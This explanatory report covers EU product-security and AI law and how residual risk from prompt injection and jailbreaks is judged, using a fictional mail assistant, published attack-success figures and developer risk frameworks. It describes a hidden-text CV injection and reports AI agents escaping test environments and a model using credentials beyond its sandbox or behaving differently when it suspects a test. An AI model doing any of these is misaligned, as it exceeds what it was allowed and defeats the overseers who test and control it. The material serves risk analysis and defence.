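| Smart home hub | Remote attackers can run any code they like on the hub | High, because they could control other connected devices | Release a patch immediately and give users guidance |
| Wi-Fi router | A memory error in a software library | Attackers can't use the flaw, because the router never calls the library's functions | Document the flaw, and perhaps remove the library in the next regular release |
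| Office laser printer | A debugging interface, left on by mistake, could let an attacker install malicious code | Very low, because the attacker would have to break a seal, take the printer apart and solder | Document the flaw, update the technical documentation and advise users |

The Act accepts some vulnerabilities, as the router and printer examples show, but in both cases it does so because attackers can't realistically exploit the flaw. Neither example supports leaving an exploitable flaw in place to avoid the expense of fixing it.

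The mail assistant is more like the hub, since an attacker can reach it from anywhere. But even a serious flaw may not need a patch immediately. The staff's list of remedies includes a workaround until an update is ready and instructions for disabling the affected feature. "Remediate" here has a looser meaning than removing a vulnerability entirely, which makes the duty achievable for prompt injection. The company could tell customers within hours to switch off automatic sending, then release a version that blocks it.

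Manufacturers must keep security updates separate from new features where this is technically feasible, so that customers don't have to accept unwanted changes to stay safe. The staff recognise that a security fix can change a product's functions, as when a manufacturer disables a vulnerable interface. Blocking automatic replies to strangers would be such a fix.

The company can't just wait for the model's provider to act. If a supplier doesn't help with a flaw in a component, the staff expect the manufacturer to disable the affected function, replace the component or write its own patch. A model that runs on the customer's computer would be such a component. A rented model on the provider's servers may not be, but under the European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026, a manufacturer must also design its product to cope with outside risks. In one of the draft's examples, an intruder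 in a back-end system sends the product malicious commands, and the manufacturer might have to make the product authenticate commands before carrying them out.

If no remedy is adequate, the manufacturer may have to withdraw or recall the product. The staff expect this to be rare and to involve mainly hardware.

### Who decides how much risk may remain?

The Commission's final guidance of July 2026 isn't binding, but the law firm Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the Act to refer to it. According to Orrick, manufacturers must compare the remaining risk with a "regulatory threshold", an appropriate level of cybersecurity given the risks. Their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy and costs don't set that level.

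This undermines part of the reasoning in the mail assistant's acceptance record. The chief operating officer relied on the company's own risk tolerance and the cost of stopping replies to outsiders. Those were reasonable grounds for an internal tool, but they would not show that the assistant was secure enough if the company sold it.

Schutzwerk explains that the threshold depends on the product's purpose, its foreseeable use, the people and assets at risk, and how long customers will use it. The Commission's staff describe a company that sells two VPNs (programs that create a private connection over a public network), one for critical infrastructure and one for homes. The company has to protect each against the risks it will face, so the infrastructure version may need stronger safeguards. By the same logic, a mail assistant for hospitals may need stronger safeguards than one for bakeries,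 even if the code is identical.

The Act doesn't give the threshold as a number. The Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards. If a manufacturer follows an officially listed standard, authorities will presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. For other risks, the manufacturer makes the first judgement and documents it. Authorities can demand these documents for at least ten years after the product goes on the market. The manufacturer still accepts residual risks, but an authority can later decide that it accepted too much risk.

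It is less clear whether manufacturers can take cost into account. In the March draft, the Commission called cost and risk tolerance "not relevant" to whether a product meets the requirements. According to Schutzwerk's summary of the final version, cost and risk tolerance don't settle the matter "on their own", which might let a manufacturer cite cost alongside other reasons. The difference may be small, because elsewhere in the draft the Commission rejected only arguments that relate "solely" to cost. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed the final version for giving manufacturers more flexibility in managing vulnerabilities.

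Some weighing of cost seems unavoidable, since a company can nearly always make a product slightly safer by spending more, and the Commission accepts that nobody can eliminate all risk. A manufacturer could reasonably choose the cheaper of two adequate safeguards, but it can't use its budget to justify an inadequate one. Orrick notes that if no available measure is adequate, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For the mail assistant, this could mean removing its ability to reply to strangers, even if customers bought it for that feature.

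### Why a warning can't replace a safeguard

Under the draft guidance, a manufacturer can't justify leaving a flaw in place by telling customers about it and letting them decide whether to accept the risk, because the Act doesn't let manufacturers transfer responsibility for a product's security to its users. Information can help customers install a product safely and understand the remaining risks, but it can't make up for a shortcoming in the design.

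Schutzwerk gives the example of a fictional system for monitoring and controlling equipment. A note that says "operate in trusted networks only" doesn't replace authentication on the control interface. The note can help only if the manufacturer really designed the product for protected networks, documented this and assessed the remaining risk.

The rule makes practical sense because customers usually can't inspect or change the design, and warning them doesn't protect the job applicant whose CV leaks. People also routinely get mail from strangers, so telling customers not to let the mail assistant read it would conflict with the product's ordinary use, and the Act requires manufacturers to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable use.

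Warnings are more useful when the design supports them. Products must have secure default settings, so the company could ship the assistant with automatic replies to strangers turned off and explain the danger to anyone who wants to turn them on. The Commission's staff accept that a manufacturer may sometimes let users reduce security, for example to work with older systems, if it assesses the risk, adds specific safeguards and gives suitable instructions. They may not accept this for a feature that is merely convenient. The company would have a stronger case if it sold an edition whose code could read only internal mail, because the product itself would then enforce the restriction.

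### The AI Act's test for high-risk systems

Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act set a similar test for high-risk AI systems. The EU postponed these articles to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

#### Article 9: acceptable residual risk

Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must reduce these until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, are "judged to be acceptable". It has three kinds of measure to consider:

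1. designing the system to eliminate or reduce risks, as far as this is technically feasible
2. adding safeguards, where appropriate, against the risks it can't eliminate
3. giving deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

The Act doesn't specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable, or what level is acceptable. The provider will usually judge, because most providers of systems on the high-risk list assess their own compliance. An authority can disagree later. A provider that has reason to think its system doesn't comply must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate.

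Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. A provider can mitigate the risk of prompt injection by restricting what the system can do, so it would have only a weak argument that the risk falls outside the Article because nobody can eliminate it.

The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand. Probabilistic thresholds suit AI systems because many of their failures happen only some of the time. Defining them beforehand makes it harder for a provider to look at the results and then choose a threshold that the system passes. But the provider could still choose a lenient threshold at the start.

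#### Article 15: attacks on the model

Suppose the company adapts its assistant to rank job applications, and an applicant adds white text to a CV that tells the assistant to put them first. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures against these AI-specific problems:

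- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components that developers use in training
- adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake"
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model.

The list doesn't name prompt injection, but the white text fits the Act's description of adversarial examples. The provider doesn't have to make the model immune, because the Article also refers to measures that detect and respond to attacks. The company could therefore extract the text from each CV, flag anything invisible to a human reader and send those applications to a recruiter.

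Article 9 also covers failures with no attacker. If the assistant ranks people with foreign names lower, the provider must deal with the risk of discrimination. The Cyber Resilience Act wouldn't require a fix because the flaw doesn't threaten anyone's security.

When the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act both apply to a product, the manufacturer can meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act and showing in its declaration of conformity that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. It must still meet the AI Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and risk management separately.

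Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a related duty under Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Each developer that signed the Code of Practice has also agreed to set its own criteria in advance for which systemic risks are acceptable, and to go ahead with a model only if the model's risks meet those criteria.

### When the flaw causes harm

Authorities can fine a company for leaving a flaw in place even if nobody has been harmed. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the maximum fine for breaching the security requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, the same as for failing to report an exploited flaw. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER VII*, a law firm's copy of the penalty rules, gives their start date as 11 December 2027, so authorities apparently can't yet use them against late reports either. Under the AI Act, the maximum for providers of high-risk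 systems is €15 million or 3% of turnover.

#### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Apart from any fines, the EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which EU countries must put it into national law. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether software counts as a product under it.

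The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it in the cloud. It therefore covers a cloud-only mail assistant that the Cyber Resilience Act generally leaves out.

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Several rules make a known flaw hard to defend:

- **Missing updates:** A manufacturer can often avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. This defence fails if the product became unsafe because the manufacturer didn't supply an update that was within its control.
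- **Undiscoverable defects:** In most EU countries, a manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It can hardly do so after a researcher has reported it.
- **Attackers:** The manufacturer remains fully liable to the injured person even if a hacker exploited the defect. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, for instance by ignoring an update.
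- **Evidence:** Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include a risk acceptance record. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The same presumption applies if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
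- **Contracts:** A manufacturer can't exclude this liability in its terms of sale.

A breach of privacy, the harm that a mail assistant is most likely to cause, isn't enough by itself for a claim under the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. If a malicious email made an assistant delete a family's photographs, the family could have a claim. The job applicant whose CV leaked would normally have to claim under the GDPR instead, which allows compensation for non-material damage such as distress.

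#### California's suit against OpenAI

A government can also sue when no rule specifically covers vulnerabilities. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that harms or endangers the public.

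Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed. According to the complaint, the company ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that its safeguards were strong. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to provide details. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

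*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, repay money that people and organisations lost, and give up any profits from those practices. The suit also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $200,000, though it might count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more.

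An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The point about other labs may help OpenAI against the claim that its testing was unusually reckless, but it doesn't address the claim that the company misled the public. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

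Without a risk acceptance record, a company would have nothing to show a court that anyone had weighed the risk. The record would also show what the company knew and when, and other companies may be tempted to write less down because so much of the case concerns what OpenAI knew. But the researcher's email and the test logs could prove the same knowledge without it. Manufacturers will have less choice from December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act will start requiring them to document the vulnerabilities they learn about.

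## How is the remaining risk judged when no patch exists?

Developers can make prompt injection and jailbreaks succeed less often, but nobody has found a way to eliminate either. Anyone who runs or sells a system built on a language model must therefore decide how much risk to tolerate. The mail assistant's owner can keep losses small by limiting what an attack can reach. Developers of the most capable models have a harder decision because misuse of their models could contribute to a catastrophe. They largely set the acceptable level of risk themselves.

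### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection can be fully fixed, because models don't separate instructions from data. The Centre advises concentrating on reducing the impact of attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI similarly compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). It still describes using automated attackers to find weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals do.

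Some people are more optimistic. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the technology news site The Decoder suggested that the model may have solved prompt injection for browser agents. Anthropic's Boris Cherny called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The optimists' best evidence is a browser test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, and none succeeded. Without those safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios. Even the result with safeguards is statistically compatible with attacks working in about 2% of similar scenarios.

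The optimists are right that attacks have become much harder, but this doesn't refute David C's argument, which is about whether a guarantee is possible. The company can reasonably use recent test results to estimate how often attacks will succeed, but it shouldn't design the assistant as if they never will.

### Attack success rates in 2026

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 also compares models from several developers on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark grew out of a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. It has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that its makers chose because they worked on many models.

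| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The best model from another developer, Muse Spark, failed 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts, and the weakest version of GPT-5.6 failed 43.9%. Anthropic, which published the comparison, has an interest in the result. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards, so this difference wouldn't favour Claude.

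Anthropic acknowledges that a fixed set of attacks can still make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt. It therefore also uses an automated attacker that improves with practice. In coding tasks, this attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. The attacker had practised on older models, so one that practised on Opus 5 might do better.

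Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test Anthropic reports.

Attack success rates also depend on what the model is doing. VentureBeat compared two results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. A rate measured on coding tasks is therefore of little use for judging the risk to an assistant that reads mail.

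### Why the number of attempts matters

A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, though. The next table compares what testers measured with what the formula for independent attempts predicts from published single-attempt rates. The late-2025 figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

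| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Opus 5, browser without safeguards | 3.7% | 10 | 31% | 9% |

The formula's prediction is too high every time because successes cluster in a few scenarios. In the browser test, about 48 attempts succeeded, all in the same 11 of 129 scenarios. Within those 11, roughly four attempts in ten succeeded.

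Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on one assistant in ten and never works on the others. The average success rate is 1%. If every assistant had that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts on each would break into about 63% of them. In this example the attacker breaks into only about 10%, but each vulnerable assistant is almost certain to be among them. The average rate doesn't show which assistants are vulnerable, so the company can find out whether its own is only by testing it.

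The formula can also be too optimistic when attempts aren't independent, for example because attackers learn from their failures. If 300 companies rent the same model, an email that works at one of them may work at many others, so many could have losses at the same time. On the other hand, Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The formula is more useful as a warning against trusting a small percentage than as a way to forecast losses.

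### Limiting what an attack can reach

Even if some attacks will succeed, the owner can limit the damage by restricting what data the assistant can read, what actions it can take, or how much it does without human involvement. Prompt injection is most dangerous when the assistant can both read private data and act on the user's behalf, so removing either ability greatly reduces the risk.

Developers already offer such restrictions. When OpenAI's browser launched, Fortune (2025) reported that its agent has a "logged out mode", in which it works without the user's account credentials, and a "Watch Mode", which keeps the user aware of what it does on sensitive sites. Anthropic's strongest setting checks incoming content for injected instructions, then checks the model's proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones.

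These checks use classifiers, programs that sort content into categories and sometimes make mistakes. In the coding test, adding the check on incoming text cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. Ordinary code that blocks the assistant from sending mail while it reads a stranger's message doesn't have an error rate of this kind, though it can have bugs.

For the mail assistant, the company can estimate its expected loss by multiplying four numbers:

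Expected loss per year = malicious emails × model's success rate × share of leaking drafts that go out × loss per leak

In its acceptance record, the company assumed that it would receive 100 malicious emails a year, that 5% of them would succeed against the model, and that employees would approve 4% of the drafts that leak data. A leak of recent mail costs the company €20,000, and we assume that a leak from the whole mailbox would cost €60,000. The attack success rate is 5% throughout the table. All the figures are invented.

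| Design | Leaks per year | Loss per leak | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends replies by itself and searches the whole mailbox | 5 | €60,000 | €300,000 |
| Sends replies by itself but searches only the past week's mail | 5 | €20,000 | €100,000 |
| Needs approval and searches the whole mailbox | 0.2 | €60,000 | €12,000 |
| Needs approval and searches only the past week's mail | 0.2 | €20,000 | €4,000 |
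| Cannot send anything while handling outside mail | 0 by this route | None | €0 |

The two restrictions in the fourth row cut the expected loss by almost 99%, even though the model is just as easy to fool. Keeping the original design but making the model ten times as resistant would only reduce the loss to €30,000, which is still above the €25,000 a year that the company's board tolerates.

The third design would meet that limit, but the board also capped the worst credible loss from a single event at €500,000. If a whole mailbox contained a merger plan worth €900,000 to a competitor, approval would make a leak less likely but would not reduce the loss. The company therefore also needs to restrict the data.

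Good restrictions also leave room for error in the success rate, which may change whenever the provider updates the model. In the fourth design, the rate could rise from 5% to about 31% before the expected loss passed €25,000. This assumes that employees keep rejecting 96% of leaking drafts, so the company should test its employees as well as the model. Its code could also pause all outside replies after three suspicious drafts in a day, which would limit the damage if one attacker found an email that worked on everybody.

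### Jailbreaks leave less to restrict

This approach works less well for jailbreaks. If a user gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, the explanation itself is harmful, and there may be no later action for the developer to block. The developer has to detect the request, refuse to answer it or control who can use the model.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a classifier for the jailbreak that had led to US export controls. The classifier blocks it "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Someone who keeps trying might still get through, so a developer also has to detect repeated attempts and suspend the accounts used.

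Restricting access is the closest equivalent to limiting an assistant's reach. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations must apply to use Mythos, which has looser ones.

Anthropic guards against chemical and biological misuse with classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty, threat monitoring, quick responses to new jailbreaks and protection against theft of the model's weights. With these measures in place, the company considers the catastrophic risk "low but still not negligible". Unlike the mail assistant's owner, it can't compare that risk with a figure in euros, and most of the people who could be harmed are not its customers.

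### How developers decide what is acceptable

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives its signatories a procedure for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, the developer must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond what the current model has reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, the developer can use other criteria. It then has to explain why a risk that meets its criteria is acceptable.

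The Code also requires a safety margin, which should account for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The risk could grow after the assessment, for example because users find ways to get more out of the model.
- The tests could have missed something the model can do.
- The safeguards could work less well than expected, for example because someone gets around them.

The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. A developer that finds a risk unacceptable, or expects it to become unacceptable soon, must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then reassess the risk.

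Each leading developer also has its own framework. Companies revise these often, so the table gives the version it describes.

| Framework | Main thresholds | What happens at a threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (2026) | Help with known or new chemical and biological weapons; dramatic acceleration of AI research; misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Anthropic applies safeguards and rates the overall risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2024 version |
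| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "High" and "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "High" requires sufficient safeguards before release; "Critical" requires them during development too | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, with a separate approach to misalignment | The company writes a safety case, an argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level | Internal governance bodies |

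Some of Anthropic's thresholds are easier to apply than others. A model reaches CB-1, the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Neither definition contains a number. Anthropic admits that it is hard to be sure whether a model has reached CB-1, and treats its recent models as if they have. In practice, this is a safety margin, because Anthropic applies the safeguards without waiting for proof.

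Version 3 of Anthropic's policy relies less on such yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of one of the company's system cards. This avoids false precision but makes the result harder for outsiders to check.

### Why Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low" risk

In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low". Misalignment means a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. The concern is a model that people rely on heavily, has access to sensitive systems, and can act on its own and hide what it is doing.

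The rating had risen earlier in the year. In April, Anthropic called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also rated the risk "very low" for Mythos 5 in June and Opus 5 in July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic kept that rating for Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November.

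Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out the reasoning behind "low" as a series of claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and that nobody has noticed, is low.
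5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. They are only "somewhat likely" to do so if the unnoticed misalignment affects everything a model does.

The argument resembles the mail assistant's calculation, but it uses words instead of numbers, and in ordinary English those words can cover a wide range of probabilities. If "very unlikely" in claim 3 means 1% and "somewhat likely" in claim 6 means 70%, the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is 0.3%. If they mean 5% and 55%, the chance is 2.25%, more than seven times as high.

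Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated test environment. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to a November article by Help Net Security. The figure was 39% for June's Mythos 5 and 3.3% for September's Opus 5.5, so nearly all of the improvement came between those two models.

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. The blogger cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during its behavioural audit. In 43% of transcripts, an automated judge found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The UK AI Security Institute reported 96% in December, but it was counting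 cases in which a pre-release version merely considered that it might be in an alignment test.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. That matters more than the percentage. If a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, 43% is harmless. If it behaves better when it does, the 3.1% could be too low. Anthropic lists the problem among the limitations of its August report, so it doesn't hide the uncertainty, but a limitation without a size can't move the rating.

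Mowshowitz (2026), an independent critic, tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the misalignment risk is "low", but describes Anthropic's ratings in general as "a function of vibes".

### Do developers mark their own homework?

Critics of these frameworks usually object that the same company writes the thresholds, tests the model, decides whether it has passed, and earns money from the release. Mowshowitz adds that the thresholds aren't specific enough. Mythos 5.2 scored higher than its predecessors on biology tests but not high enough to reach CB-2, and Mowshowitz wants to know what score would have reached it.

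Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic changed its thresholds for AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons between its February and August risk reports. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it must first announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Revising a threshold can be sensible, since a 2024 guess about dangerous capabilities may have been wrong, but it looks worse when a model is close to the threshold.

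Developers reply that outsiders test their models too, but the evidence on this is mixed. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed whether Opus 5.5 would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. It had ten working days of access for tests on five tasks. METR wrote the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR also states that it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold, so Anthropic still rated the risk itself, with METR's tests as evidence.

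The grade matters most in close cases, such as AI research. In September, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was below its threshold, partly because its internal measures didn't show that AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. By November, according to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks Mythos 5.2 should have crossed the threshold. The critics have the better argument on this point. Although Anthropic could answer that 1.9 is less than 2 and that the increase has to be sustained, a safety margin is meant to avoid relying on such a small difference when the estimate is so uncertain.

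Another reply is that developers do sometimes rate their own risks as worse. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August without being forced to. It also disclosed that a classifier had left a gap in its protection that the company didn't notice for eleven months, and raised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. This is evidence of honesty, but the gap also shows that a sincere rating can be wrong for most of a year when it depends on a safeguard nobody has checked.

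Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2, an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, is weaker evidence of restraint. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons for the decision, including that the model may be too specialised for other users or that releasing it could help competitors.

Outsiders could check more of this work, though they couldn't take over all of it at present, because developers know their models best and have the most access to them. Before running its tests, a developer could publish the score that would count as crossing a threshold and the size of its safety margin. It could then let an evaluator such as METR decide whether the model had crossed it. The EU's AI Office could press for this, since signatories of the Code have to send it their frameworks and a report on each model.
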